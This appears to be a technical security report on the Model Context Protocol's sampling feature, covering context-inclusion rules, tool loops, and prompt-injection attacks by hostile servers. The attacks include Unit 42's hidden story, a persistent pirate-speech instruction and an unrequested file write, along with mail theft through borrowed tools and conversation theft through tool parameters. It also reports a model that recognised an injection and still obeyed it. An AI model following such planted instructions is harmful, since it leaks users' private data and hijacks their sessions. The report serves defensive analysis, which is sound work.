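These definitions leave "context" unexplained. Suppose a user writes, "Summarise lease.pdf. I may have to move out in March, so I want to know whether I can end it early." On one reading, `thisServer` covers only material from the summarising server, such as the results of its earlier tool calls. The server has already seen that material, so attaching it reveals almost nothing. On another reading, it covers the message that led to the tool call, which includes the user's plans for March. `allServers` could mean the results from every server, the whole conversation or even the definitions of every server's tools. Two clients could both follow the specification and expose very different amounts of private data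 to the same server.

The wording for `allServers` has a further problem, because each Model Context Protocol (MCP) client connects to exactly one server and, taking the wording literally, would have nothing to add beyond `thisServer`. The designers presumably meant the host to collect the context, since the MCP architecture makes the host responsible for combining context across clients.

Chafik (2025), in *Sampling With Tools*, called context inclusion "ambiguously defined" and suggested that the difficulty of implementing it may have contributed to the low adoption of sampling. He was unsure of the original intention, but suggested that the two values may have meant something close to letting the model call the tools of one server or of all servers.

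The schema lets the client ignore the request for context (MAY) without reporting that it has done so, and the client's reply has no standard field for reporting it. A server therefore has to send a prompt that works with or without the context, though a hostile server can instruct the model to repeat any other text it has received and then read the reply.

Because clients may ignore the field, they can isolate context without any change to the protocol. A client can treat every request from every server as if the field were set to `none` and still comply with the specification.

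### The principle that servers should not see the conversation

The architecture page of Model Context Protocol (2024) already included the principle that the conversation stays with the host. Under this principle, servers receive "only necessary contextual information", and the host controls interactions between servers and enforces the boundaries. The page presents this as a design principle, with a lower-case "should", so testers have nothing definite to check.

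`allServers` fits this principle badly but doesn't quite contradict it, because the client adds the context to the model's prompt and sends the server only the model's answer. If the summarising server requests a summary that suits the user's purpose, the model can read about the move in March and return a paragraph on early termination without the server seeing the user's message.

That defence works only if the server's operator is honest, because the server writes the instructions that the model receives with the context and can ask for the user's messages word for word. The only safeguards left are that the model may refuse to repeat them and that the user may notice them in the answer, if the client shows it. If the client doesn't attach the conversation, neither safeguard is needed for that call.

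The principle also doesn't specify who judges what is "necessary". With `includeContext`, the server requests context and the client decides what to include. But the client can base that decision only on the server's prompt, so it can't easily determine which of the user's earlier messages a summary needs.

### SEP-1577 and the two new declarations

Olivier Chafik submitted SEP-1577, a proposal to change the MCP specification, on 30 September 2025, and the maintainers included it in the November revision. Its main purpose was to support tool calls during sampling. Without that support, a server had to describe any tool for the model in its prompt and use its own code to extract the call from the model's text. Chafik also wanted to encourage clients to implement sampling without context.

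The proposal put tools and context under separate sub-capabilities, which are settings inside the `sampling` declaration. A client that supports tools but not context now declares:

```json
{
  "capabilities": {
    "sampling": { "tools": {} }
  }
}
```

A client that supports context adds `"context": {}`, and one that supports only plain requests leaves the braces empty, as in 2024. The declaration is still coarse, since `tools` doesn't limit which tools a server may define or how many rounds it may run. But it lets a client accept the new tools feature and decline the older context feature.

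The November revision "soft-deprecated" `thisServer` and `allServers`, which means they still worked, but servers should avoid them and a later revision might remove them. The current Model Context Protocol schema marks them as deprecated, without the "soft", and schedules their removal for no later than that of sampling itself. The entry for SEP-1577 in the protocol's November 2025 list of changes mentions only tool calling, so a developer who read no further could miss the proposal's change to context.

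### An error for tools and none for context

The specification treats the two sub-capabilities differently when a server makes a request that the client has not declared.

| | Undeclared tools | Undeclared context |
|---|---|---|
| The server | MUST NOT send the request | SHOULD NOT use `thisServer` or `allServers` |
| The client, if the request arrives anyway | MUST return an error | MAY ignore the field |

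SEP-1577 contains a matching, struck-through requirement that a request for undeclared context MUST produce an error. Chafik doesn't explain the deletion, but compatibility is a likely reason. Before November 2025, a server could send `thisServer` to any client that supported sampling, and no client could have declared `context` because the setting didn't exist. A mandatory error would have broken those exchanges. Ignoring the field usually makes the answer less relevant, whereas ignoring a list of tools can leave the server waiting for a tool call that the model can't make.

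The rule for tools is easy to test by connecting a server to a client that hasn't declared `tools`, sending a request that includes a tool, and checking that the client returns an error. The rule is also a better safeguard against a hostile server because it requires the client to refuse, whereas the June 2025 rule against using undeclared capabilities relies on the server to restrain itself.

The rule for context is much harder to test, because a client returns an ordinary answer whether it ignores the field or attaches the entire conversation. The tester would have to plant a distinctive phrase in the conversation and ask the model to repeat it through sampling, and the model might not comply.

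The deletion also removed the rule that would have stopped clients from attaching undeclared context by requiring them to return an error instead. Without it, a developer could update a client to the November revision, keep the old code that honours `allServers`, and never declare `context`. The Model Context Protocol sampling page requires clients to declare `tools` to receive requests with tools, but has no equivalent requirement for `context`. A missing `context` entry therefore suggests that the client withholds the conversation, but doesn't guarantee it.

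Returning an error would have added little protection against a hostile server, because a client that silently drops the field discloses no more than one that returns an error. The stricter wording would mainly have helped users of careless clients, and there are probably few such clients. In the documentation for the official Python library, Model Context Protocol advises server developers not to use the field because it needs "a capability almost no client declares".

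For tools, the same library checks on the server's side that the client has declared `sampling.tools`. If it hasn't, the call fails before the library sends anything. GitHub contributor olaservo took a similar approach in a code change for Everything, a server that demonstrates the protocol's features. The change adds a tool that runs a sampling loop, and the server offers the tool only to clients that have declared support. Both checks only help honest servers avoid a failed request.

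### How the tool loop works

The server defines the tools in a sampling request and runs them. For example, if the summarising server receives a manual too long for one prompt, it could send the model the table of contents and define a tool, `read_section`, which the model can call in a loop to get one section at a time.

1. The server sends a sampling request with its prompt and a definition of `read_section`.
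2. The client should show the request to the user. It then passes the prompt and the definition to the model.
3. The model's output is a call to `read_section` for section 12. The client returns this output to the server, marked `toolUse` to show why the model stopped.
4. The server runs its own code, which reads section 12 from the file.
5. The server sends a new sampling request containing the original prompt, the model's call and the text of section 12.
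6. The client runs the model again. The exchange repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer or the server stops asking.

The server can also set the `toolChoice` mode to `auto`, the default, which leaves the choice to the model; `required`, which makes the model call at least one tool; or `none`, which forbids tool calls. Chafik expected some servers to use `required` to get structured data. If a server defines a single tool and requires the model to call it, the model has to fit its answer to the tool's input schema, and the server never needs to run the tool.

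Every tool call in the history must have a matching result, and a message that contains results must contain nothing else. These rules exist for compatibility with the formats that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use for tool calls. They don't separate data from instructions, because a hostile server can still write an instruction inside a result or put it in a separate message after the results.

The loop lets the server's author do more with the user's model than a single prompt allows, but it costs the user more. The client works much as before, receiving a prompt, running the model once and returning the output. It doesn't have to run any tools, which keeps the feature fairly simple for client developers and has a security benefit.

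### Other servers' tools and the mail example

In a sampling request, the model receives only the tools that the requesting server listed, not the host's registry of all servers' tools, and the client sends any tool call back to that server. A later version of the Model Context Protocol sampling page more explicitly describes the tool definitions as "scoped to the sampling request" and adds that they don't have to match registered tools.

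Suppose the user has also connected a mail server with a tool named `search_mail`. The summarising server can copy the tool's name and description into its own request, and the model may well call the tool. But the call goes to the summarising server, which has no access to the mailbox. It obtains only the search terms that the model wrote in response to the server's prompt.

This protection depends on the client adding no tools of its own. In a list of possible follow-ups, Chafik describes a client that would let the model call other servers' tools during sampling. The user would choose the tools when approving the request, with the requesting server's own tools switched on by default. He notes that this needs no change to the protocol, so a client could do it and still comply.

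He also warns that if a user approves a Gmail tool by mistake, the "server gets access to their private emails through sampling". With the summarising server, the attack would take four steps.

1. The server asks the model to summarise the file and to include any recent messages about password resets.
2. The model calls `search_mail`, which the user has just allowed.
3. The client runs the search with the user's access to the mailbox and gives the results to the model.
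4. The model includes the messages in its answer, and the client sends the answer to the summarising server.

`includeContext` stays at `none` throughout, so the server receives no part of the conversation, yet it still reads the user's mail. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The user could still stop the leak by reading the answer before the client releases it. Chafik suggests that clients might need a classifier to detect suspicious requests, but they would then depend again on judging wording, which structural controls avoid.

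Another of Chafik's follow-ups carries much less risk. The client would run the loop itself but use only the requesting server's tools, so the server wouldn't have to send repeated requests. Chafik marks this option as safe because the model can't reach any other server. A client that offers the wider version should at least leave other servers' tools off by default and ask the user about each one separately, since a user who wants a summary has no obvious reason to grant access to a mailbox.

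### What the server still sees

Now suppose that the client attaches no context and adds no tools. When the user asks about the lease, the summarising server still sees:

- **The arguments of the tool call.** These include the name of the file and anything else the model put into the tool's input fields. The server can then read the file itself.
- **Its own prompt.** The server wrote it, so it learns nothing new, and the client doesn't have to tell it about any edits the user makes.
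- **The answer.** The client returns the model's text (or the user's edited version), the name of the model and the reason it stopped.

The arguments can leak the conversation, because the model that writes them has read it. The server designs the input schema, so a hostile server could add a field called `background` with the description "everything the user has said about this document and why they need it". If the model fills it in as it would any other field, the user's plans for March reach the server in the original tool call, before sampling begins. Setting `includeContext` to `none` does not prevent this, because that setting applies only to sampling requests.

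Isolation keeps the conversation confidential during the sampling call. Without it, a server could request the whole conversation directly. The server must instead get the main model to copy private data into a tool argument, where the client can show it to the user or block it.

It does not protect the integrity of the conversation. The server's result still enters the conversation, and the server does not have to return what the model wrote. It can append a sentence such as "In all later replies, follow the instructions below", and the main model will read it together with the user's messages and the full registry of tools. Unit 42 hijacked a conversation this way in one of its demonstrated attacks.

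A loss of integrity can then lead to a loss of confidentiality. If the added sentence tells the model to include the user's recent messages in the next call to `summarize_file` and the model complies, the server receives the text that the client had withheld from sampling. The attack takes two tool calls and works even if the client has no errors.

Isolation helps integrity in one narrow case. If a client honours `allServers`, text from a hostile server can end up in an honest server's prompt and change the answer that server receives. Using `none` prevents this by limiting the prompt to what the honest server sent. The hostile server can still influence the main conversation through its own tool results.

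To protect the conversation as well, the host would have to control what comes back. It could accept only a number or a choice from a fixed list, or it could keep the summary away from any model call that can use powerful tools. The first method can't work here because a summary is free text, and the second prevents the model from acting on what it has learned from the lease.

### Passing the user's aim as a parameter

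Isolation also takes useful information away from honest servers. The user wants to know about ending the lease early, but a server that receives only `lease.pdf` will request a general summary from the model. The summary may cover the rent, the deposit and the repairs but leave out the early-termination clause. The main model can't correct this when it writes its reply, because it receives only the summary.

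The server's author can solve much of the problem by adding a parameter for the user's aim. The call might then contain:

```json
{
  "name": "summarize_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "lease.pdf",
    "focus": "Can the tenant end the lease early, and what would it cost?"
  }
}
```

The server copies `focus` into its sampling prompt, so the model can now look for the right clause. In effect, the main model has read the conversation for the server and passed on one sentence of it.

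A parameter like this is much easier to inspect than attached context. A user can read one sentence before approving the call, and a client can record it, limit its length or search it for passwords. A conversation of 20,000 tokens is too long to check each time, and attaching it would add 8 cents to every sampling request at the earlier prices. The parameter's meaning is clearer than that of `thisServer` because the schema names it and describes what it should contain.

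But the main model has to decide what to include before it has seen the lease, and in this example it left out the move in March. If the lease requires six months' notice, the user may not be able to leave on time, and the summary won't mention the conflict. The model writing the summary could have noticed the conflict if the conversation had been attached. The main model might still make the connection later if the summary mentions the notice period.

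The opposite mistake is to disclose too much. The model might write, "The tenant is leaving her husband and needs to move out in March without his knowledge", if the user had explained this earlier. That sentence could improve the summary slightly, but the server doesn't need it. A careful description of the parameter, such as "one question about the document, without personal details", makes such disclosure less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the model still chooses the words.

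Restricting a parameter to fixed values limits how much each call can reveal. If `focus` accepts only "costs", "dates", "repairs" or "termination", that field can reveal at most two bits per call, whereas a 200-character free-text field can hold a password or an address. The four options work reasonably well for leases but badly for other documents, so the author of a general summarising tool would probably choose free text. A hostile author certainly would, so the client has to set any limit it relies on.

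A server can also ask the user directly, through a feature called elicitation. As the Model Context Protocol guide to client features describes it, the server requests missing information while it processes a tool call, and the client collects the user's answer. The summarising server could ask, "What do you want to know about this lease?" The user then chooses what to disclose, but is interrupted and has to repeat something they have already typed. A hostile server can ask for more than it needs, though users are more likely to notice a question addressed to them than a field that the model fills in.

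For most tools, a short parameter is a better default than attached context. The summarising tool needs one question, and the travel server needs a departure time and a maximum number of layovers, which all fit in named fields. Parameters suit open-ended work less well. A debugging tool may need to know which fixes the user has already tried and rejected, and those details can be scattered over an hour of conversation. The model would then have to write a long account, and the user would again have too much text to check.

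MCP's maintainers later used explicit parameters for another purpose. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 revision, a server that needs to keep track of something between calls issues a handle, a short label for the stored data, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. A handle is easy to pass on accurately because the server can determine in advance exactly what it will need. To pass on a user's aim, the main model has to infer what the server will need, and it can be wrong even when no program involved is built to deceive.

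## Late 2025: three demonstrated attacks set against the three controls

Less than two weeks after the November revision, Unit 42 had published an article demonstrating three attacks in which a malicious server used sampling against a widely used coding assistant. The article was public by 6 December 2025, when OffSeq's *New Prompt Injection Attack Vectors Through MCP Sampling*, an entry in a threat database, linked to it. mcp-security-workshop's *mcp vulnerability catalog* (2026) also dates the work to December. Ashkenazi's *Is your AI safe?* (2025) had already named sampling in June as one of two features behind several new attacks on MCP.

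### The assistant and the malicious server

Unit 42 withholds the assistant's name because other coding assistants that support sampling may have the same weakness. The researchers built their server from Everything, the program that demonstrates MCP's features, and gave it a tool called `code_summarizer`. As advertised, the tool takes the user's code and uses sampling to send the model a fixed request for a summary. In all three demonstrations, the user asked for a summary of a source file, and the server added a hidden instruction to the request it sent the model.

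Unit 42's threat model assumes the server is already connected, and it excludes both the tricks an attacker might use to get it installed and ordinary software flaws such as buffer overflows. Getting a server connected may not be very hard. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes research by Adversa AI, a security company, on the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Each tool reads a project's configuration files, which can name MCP servers to start. When a developer opens a downloaded project, the tool asks whether to trust it, and the default answer is yes, so pressing Enter once can start a hostile server.

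### What each attack achieved

In the first demonstration, the model wrote the requested summary and then a short fictional story. The server's log recorded both, but the assistant displayed only the summary. Unit 42 put the extra output at about 1,000 words, which would cost a little under three cents at the earlier output price.

The assistant condenses tool output before showing it, which happened to hide the story. A user could still have found the story by expanding the raw output. Unit 42 notes that other clients may show the full text or warn the user, and that the attack may not work as well there.

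A more careful attacker could hide the story without this help. The server receives the model's answer before it returns the tool's result, so it can return the summary without the story. Even a client that displayed every tool result in full would then show nothing unusual. To find the story, the user would have to see the model's answer before the client releases it to the server. The specification recommends that clients show it (SHOULD), but the assistant apparently did not, since Unit 42 found the story only in the expanded output.

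In the second demonstration, the model's answer contained an instruction about how to speak, which became part of the conversation. The user then asked for improvements to the code and told the assistant not to use any tools. The assistant replied with eight suggestions in the style of a pirate. Because it used no tools, the effect must have come from text already in the conversation.

The article shows one such reply, so it is unclear how long the effect would last. Unit 42 warns that more sophisticated instructions could make the assistant dangerous. This is plausible, but a model that follows an instruction to talk like a pirate may still refuse to leak a password.

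In the third demonstration, the assistant wrote a file the user had not asked for. The model's answer mentioned the file only within the summary, where most users would probably overlook it.

These results show that the attacks can work, but not how often. Unit 42 tested one client and did not name its model or report how many attempts each attack took. Success rates could depend heavily on the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested a related attack called tool poisoning, in which a server plants instructions in its tool descriptions, input schemas or results. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of tests with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro.

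### Where the file-writing call happened

The third demonstration is the hardest to interpret, because Unit 42 does not make clear which run of the model called the file-writing tool, `writeFile`. In the main text, the model calls it while producing the summary, which suggests the sampling run. In a caption, the assistant follows the malicious request and invokes the tool, which fits the main conversation better. The file is also named `tmp.txt` in the text but `everything_summary.log` in a screenshot.

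Which defence would have worked depends on whether the model called `writeFile` during the sampling run or the main model called it afterwards. Before November 2025, a sampling request had no field for tools, so the model could call `writeFile` during the sampling run only if the assistant had added its own tools. A client can prevent that by adding none. But if the server returned the model's answer as a tool result and the main model then called `writeFile`, the attack was another case of a hijacked conversation, and keeping tools out of the sampling run would not have stopped it.

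The demonstration also gave the attacker very little, because the malicious server supplied `writeFile` itself, and a server that runs on the user's machine can usually write files without involving a model. The attack is more valuable if the malicious server is on another computer or in a sandbox and the file-writing tool belongs to a different server. Unit 42 mentions that another server could supply the tool, but did not demonstrate it.

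### The attacks against the controls

Unit 42 promises to "examine and evaluate mitigation strategies" but reports no tests of them. It recommends capability declarations, context isolation and rate limiting in one sentence. Readers have to infer the controls' likely effects from how the attacks work.

The table separates two kinds of limit. Unit 42's sentence recommends capping how often a server may use sampling. Elsewhere in the article, Unit 42 recommends token limits for each type of operation, which would include a limit on the length of each answer.

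| Control | Hidden story | Instruction that persists | Unrequested file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not supporting sampling | Stops it | Closes this route, but the server can put the instruction in a tool result | Closes this route, but a tool result can prompt the same call |
| Cap on frequency | Misses it, because one request is enough | Misses it | Misses it |
| Ceiling on output | Limits the loss | Misses it, because one sentence is enough | Misses it, because the call is short |
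| Withholding the conversation history | No effect | No effect | Does not stop the write |

The server asks for the hidden story in the same request as the summary the user wants, so a frequency cap cannot block the story without also blocking the summary. An output ceiling works better. If the summary takes 400 tokens and the client stops every answer at 600, the model can write about 150 words of the story instead of 1,000. The server could ask for the story first, but then the ceiling would cut off the summary and the user would probably notice.

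An attacker can get around that too, by producing the summary with an ordinary algorithm and using the whole answer for other work. The ceiling still limits each answer to 600 tokens, and the frequency cap allows ten requests a minute, so the attacker gets at most 6,000 output tokens a minute. The two limits are much more useful together than either is alone, though long prompts need a separate limit.

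Context isolation has almost no effect on these attacks because none of them needed the user's earlier messages. Unit 42 lists data theft as a possible consequence but did not demonstrate it. The study therefore provides no evidence that isolation fails to protect confidentiality.

Only the first row removes the sampling route completely, and it removes the feature as well.

### How much of this needs sampling

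In the second demonstration, the server had the model write an instruction, received it and presumably returned it as the tool's result. The server could have put the instruction in the result without using the model. This would be simpler and more reliable, since the model might refuse to write it, and would also work on clients that do not support sampling.

The argument depends on how the instruction reached the conversation. Unit 42 writes that the model's answer "becomes part of the conversation context" but does not explain how. If the assistant copied the sampling exchange into the main conversation, the instruction may have appeared as the assistant's own earlier words. A model might give those more weight than a tool's output, in which case sampling would have given the attack an advantage. A client can prevent this by keeping the sampling exchange separate from the main conversation.

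Researchers had already hijacked conversations by other routes:

- **Tool descriptions.** Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that the client adds these to the model's context as soon as a server connects, so they can influence the model before it calls any tool. Embrace The Red's *MCP* makes the same point.
- **Results, errors and logs.** According to mcp-security-workshop, the security company CyberArk injected instructions in July 2025 through tool results, error messages, log messages, and both the contents and the descriptions of resources.
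- **Prompt templates.** *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes servers that add instructions to the ready-made prompts they offer users.

Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of 12 frameworks for building applications around language models and found that this text generally reaches the model without any check. They found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any of the frameworks, but one, Pydantic AI, blocked some attacks by accident because it rejects tools with duplicate names.

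An attacker can also cause a covert tool call without sampling. mcp-security-workshop describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, in which a user had connected a malicious server and a trusted WhatsApp server. The description of a malicious tool led the model to read the user's WhatsApp history and send it out in a message. The model did not have to call the malicious tool. This is more serious than Unit 42's temporary file, because the attacker used another server's access to take private data.

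Similar attacks can steal the conversation itself. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool description makes the model forward the whole history when the user types a chosen phrase. mcp-security-workshop reports that in May 2025 HiddenLayer, another security company, obtained conversation histories by giving tool parameters suggestive names. In both cases the main model discloses the conversation, as with the `background` field in the lease example, so withholding the conversation from sampling requests does not prevent the attack.

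Of the three attacks, token theft benefits most from sampling, because the server receives the model's output directly and decides what to pass on. Without sampling, a malicious tool result might still persuade the main model to write a long story, but the story would appear in the conversation or in the arguments of another tool call, where the client could show it to the user.

Some evidence suggests that sampling makes other injections more effective. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) report success rates of 67.2% for injection through sampling and 52.1% for manipulated tool responses. However, they tested only three models, all from 2024. They also wrote new attacks for sampling but adapted many of the others from existing tests, so the difference may come from the attacks rather than the channel.

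### Approval before tools run

Unit 42 recommends that clients require explicit approval before any tool runs. If the client had asked before calling `writeFile`, the user could have refused, regardless of which run of the model made the call. This requirement fills the largest gap in the last column of the table. It would not have prevented the story or the pirate speech, which needed no tool call beyond the summary the user wanted.

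Approval also depends on the user recognising a bad request. Someone who has just asked for a summary may see nothing odd about saving it to a file. A hostile server can also deliberately worsen approval fatigue. mcp-security-workshop describes servers that trigger one consent request after another until the user chooses "Always Allow". Hidden characters can make the text on the screen differ from the text the model reads. Embrace The Red warns that even a cautious user who inspects a tool's description may not see the instructions in it.

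Operating system restrictions do not rely on the user's attention. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking all file writes outside the project's workspace. This is a firmer defence against serious damage, but it might not have stopped Unit 42's demonstration, in which the assistant wrote the file to a local folder. The rule would have allowed this if the folder was inside the workspace.

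NVIDIA also recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. That would stop a more dangerous version of the attack, in which the model adds another hostile server to the user's configuration. It would also stop the assistant from making legitimate changes to those files, so the developer would have to edit them by hand.

Following the MCP specification's recommendation to show the user each sampling answer would have helped with the first two attacks. Most users would notice a 1,000-word story below a code summary, and the instruction in the second attack was visible in the model's answer. But a hostile server can change the answer afterwards, so the client would have to show the tool's result too.

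The client should also make clear who wrote the prompt. Maloyan and Namiot found no visual distinction between server-written and user-written prompts in Claude Desktop and the coding assistants Cursor and Continue. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, according to the community list of May 2026, Claude Desktop and Cursor don't support sampling. Clients that support it would be a better test.

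### Request templates

Unit 42 also recommends strict templates that separate the user's content from the server's changes. It gives no example, but for the summarising server, the client might store a fixed instruction to summarise a file in at most 150 words. The server would supply only the text of the file, and the client would put it in a marked section below the instruction. The server would then no longer have a place to add an open-ended request for a story.

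The server can still hide the request in the text it claims to have read from the file. The model may follow the request, although it now conflicts with a clear instruction from the client and the word limit makes a long story less likely. The client could read the file itself to check that the server has added nothing, but it would then be doing most of the server's work, and the file's author might have planted an instruction anyway.

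Templates also take away much of the flexibility that makes sampling useful. The travel server needs a template for comparing flights, and the debugging tool needs one that can include a changing history of errors and attempted fixes. Someone has to write each template, and a sampling request has no standard field for the type of task. If servers chose their own templates, a hostile server would pick whichever gave it the most freedom.

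Templates seem practical for a company that runs a few servers for known tasks. A general-purpose code editor would need so many templates, or such loose ones, that they would protect it much less. In either case, a template on the request could not control what the server puts in its tool result.

### Filtering requests and responses

Unit 42 recommends scanning sampling requests for hidden instructions and removing instruction-like phrases from the model's answers. Both checks happen before the server returns its tool result, so in the second attack the server could add the instruction back after a filter removed it from the model's answer. To protect the conversation, the client has to check the tool result the server returns. This check would also cover servers that never use sampling.

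Filters that look for suspicious wording miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that applies recommended checks to tool descriptions by matching patterns in the text. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44%) and nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). At that rate, a user who connected servers with 50 harmless tools could expect three or four false alarms.

Tool results are probably harder to filter than descriptions, because they can contain almost anything. A summary of a programming guide may correctly state that all future requests must use a new address. A summary of the Everything server's source code, the file Unit 42 used in its tests, might mention the prompts that the program sends. A strict filter would damage summaries like these, possibly without the user knowing, while a loose one would let more attacks through.

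Attackers can also change their wording. Shaikh and Montaruli's list of attacks includes instructions written in another language, written in code or split between several places. A filter that uses a language model could recognise more of these, but it would need another model call for each result. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as prompt injection and then carried it out anyway, so ordinary software should block any result that the model flags.

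Filtering is much more dependable when it only removes invisible characters and terminal colour codes. Almost no summary needs them, and the client can remove them without judging the meaning of the text. This makes it harder to hide instructions from the user, but it does not stop an instruction in plain English, which is all that Unit 42's attacks required.

### Replications and responses from client makers

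No one seems to have published an independent replication of the three demonstrations. Blueinfy's *Model Context Protocol Sampling Attack* (2026) restates Unit 42's results and much of its advice but adds no test. The entry in mcp-security-workshop's catalogue mentions prompts for cryptocurrency mining and covert network requests, neither of which Unit 42 demonstrated. Multiple descriptions of the attacks should therefore not be counted as separate evidence.

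Because Unit 42 does not name the assistant, other researchers cannot test it or check whether its maker has changed how it displays tool output. Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, but does not report any response from the assistant's maker.

Vendors' responses to tool poisoning give some idea of how such a report might be received. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected them all. They conclude that "no layer of the stack claims ownership of agent security". A framework developer can reasonably reply that the model should ignore hostile instructions, and a model developer can just as reasonably reply that the framework should not have passed them on. Either way, the user still has a client that sends unchecked text to the model.

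## January 2026: a measured trade-off between isolation and useful work

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot published a preprint that attempts to measure how often attacks succeed and to test a defence, neither of which Unit 42 had done. They also measured how many ordinary tasks an assistant still completes when the client restricts the movement of data between servers, which gives a rough estimate of how much useful work is lost to one form of context isolation.

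### The experiment

The two researchers connected three language models to five MCP servers. Four servers handle files, Git repositories, SQLite databases and Slack messages, and the fifth is a hostile server that the researchers wrote. The attacker can control one server or plant text in a document that a server retrieves, but cannot change the model or the host.

Of the 847 attack scenarios, 312 come from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt-injection tests for models that use tools. The other 137 are new and cover sampling and attacks that spread from one server to another. As a baseline, the researchers gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, without MCP, with the same injected text and prompting.

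| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a retrieved document | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, and the overall rate doubles. Maloyan and Namiot, however, describe this as an increase of 23–41%.

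It is less clear that MCP causes the increase. The paper attributes the largest rise to the lack of boundaries between servers, because the model reads every server's output as one stream of text. But a model that calls two functions directly also reads both results as one stream. If the tools, injected text and prompts were really the same, something else must differ, perhaps how the MCP version formats tool results. A second comparison, with published results for the same test collections, gives a smaller increase of 7 to 15 points.

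Attacks also succeeded more often when more servers were connected. With one server under the attacker's control, the success rate was 47.8% when it was the only server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Disconnecting servers that a task does not need is therefore a simple precaution that requires no change to the protocol.

### Old models and newer tests

The three models are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger models. No one seems to have rerun the 847 scenarios on a model from 2026. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a later benchmark with 2,592 attempted runs, also used older models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families.

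*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) provides the closest comparison of model generations, though it tests WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to a model. Two attacks that exploit how pages register tools succeeded every time on the older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

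The success of attacks that rely on a persuasive tool description depended more on the model. One such attack worked 75% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked slightly more often on GPT-5.4 (78%) than on GPT-4o (72%). Shaikh and Montaruli's results for tool poisoning also varied widely between models. The percentages in the January preprint are therefore a poor guide to the risk with any current model, though its comparison of isolation rules may still be informative.

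### Three levels of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot compared rules for whether data from one server may reach another. These rules are separate from `includeContext`, which concerns what a client adds to a sampling prompt. In their example of a legitimate flow, a user asks the assistant to read a configuration file through one server and then query a database through another. A client can allow this freely, ask the user first or forbid it.

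| Rule for data between servers | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict separation | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Moving from no restriction to approval lowers attack success by 29.6 points and task completion by 6.8 points. Moving from approval to strict separation lowers attack success by a further 23.0 points and task completion by another 25.6. For each point of task completion lost, attack success falls by 4.4 points in the first step and 0.9 in the second.

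Which rule to use also depends on how often attacks occur, because most tasks involve none. Suppose an attacker targets one task in 1,000. Over 1,000 tasks, approval prevents about 0.3 successful attacks and causes 68 more tasks to fail, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 230 times as much harm as a failed task. Going further, to strict separation, is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 1,100 times as much harm. Either rule is easily worthwhile if an attack could steal a customer database, but not if it could only produce a misleading summary of a public web page.

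Better models weaken the case for strict separation. If a new model cut all three attack rates to a tenth, the second step would lower attack success by only 2.3 points. It would still lower task completion by about 25.6 points, because the client would block the same legitimate tasks.

The drop in completed tasks also depends on how often a user's tasks need data to pass from one server to another. If strict separation makes all of these tasks fail and does not affect the rest, completion is 94.2% × (1 − s), where s is the share of tasks that need such a transfer. At the reported completion rate of 61.8%, s would have been about 34% in the experiment. For a user with one such task in twenty, completion would fall only to about 89.5%, and strict separation would be a much better trade-off. The researchers do not report the share, which makes their completion figures hard to apply to other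 users.

They also don't explain how the client recognises that data has crossed. A model can reword a sentence from one server before putting it into a call to another, so a search for copied text would miss it. A safer rule would treat every call to a second server as a crossing once the first has returned anything, but this would interrupt or block many harmless tasks. Perfect separation should stop every attack that spreads between servers, so the remaining 8.7% suggests that some data still got through or that the test counted other kinds of success.

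### How much depends on careful users

Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the 31.7% figure assumes users review each approval prompt carefully. They did not test real users, and they warn that approval fatigue would make the rule less effective in practice.

If users carefully review a share q of the prompts and accept the others without reading them, the attack success rate is (61.3 − 29.6q)%. When they review half of the prompts, attacks succeed 46.5% of the time, and approval provides half the benefit it would if they reviewed every prompt.

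The researchers also tried a defence that needs no new software, a system prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. Attack success fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Under the same assumptions, approval enforced by the client does better than this instruction only if users review more than about 48% of the approval prompts. However, the instruction depends on the model obeying it, and the researchers don't report how it affected task completion.

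### How AttestMCP works

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to the protocol, AttestMCP, with four main parts.

- **Capability certificates.** A certificate authority, an organisation that other programs trust to issue signed statements, certifies the server's name and the types of feature it may use. The client checks the signature and the expiry date.
- **Authenticated messages.** Each message carries the server's name, the time, a random number used only once and a code computed from the message with a secret key. An outsider who alters the message cannot compute a matching code, and the client rejects a copy of an old message.
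- **Origin labels.** The client marks every sampling request with the server that sent it, so that the request no longer looks like the user's own words.
- **Approval of data flows.** The client asks the user before data from one server reaches another.

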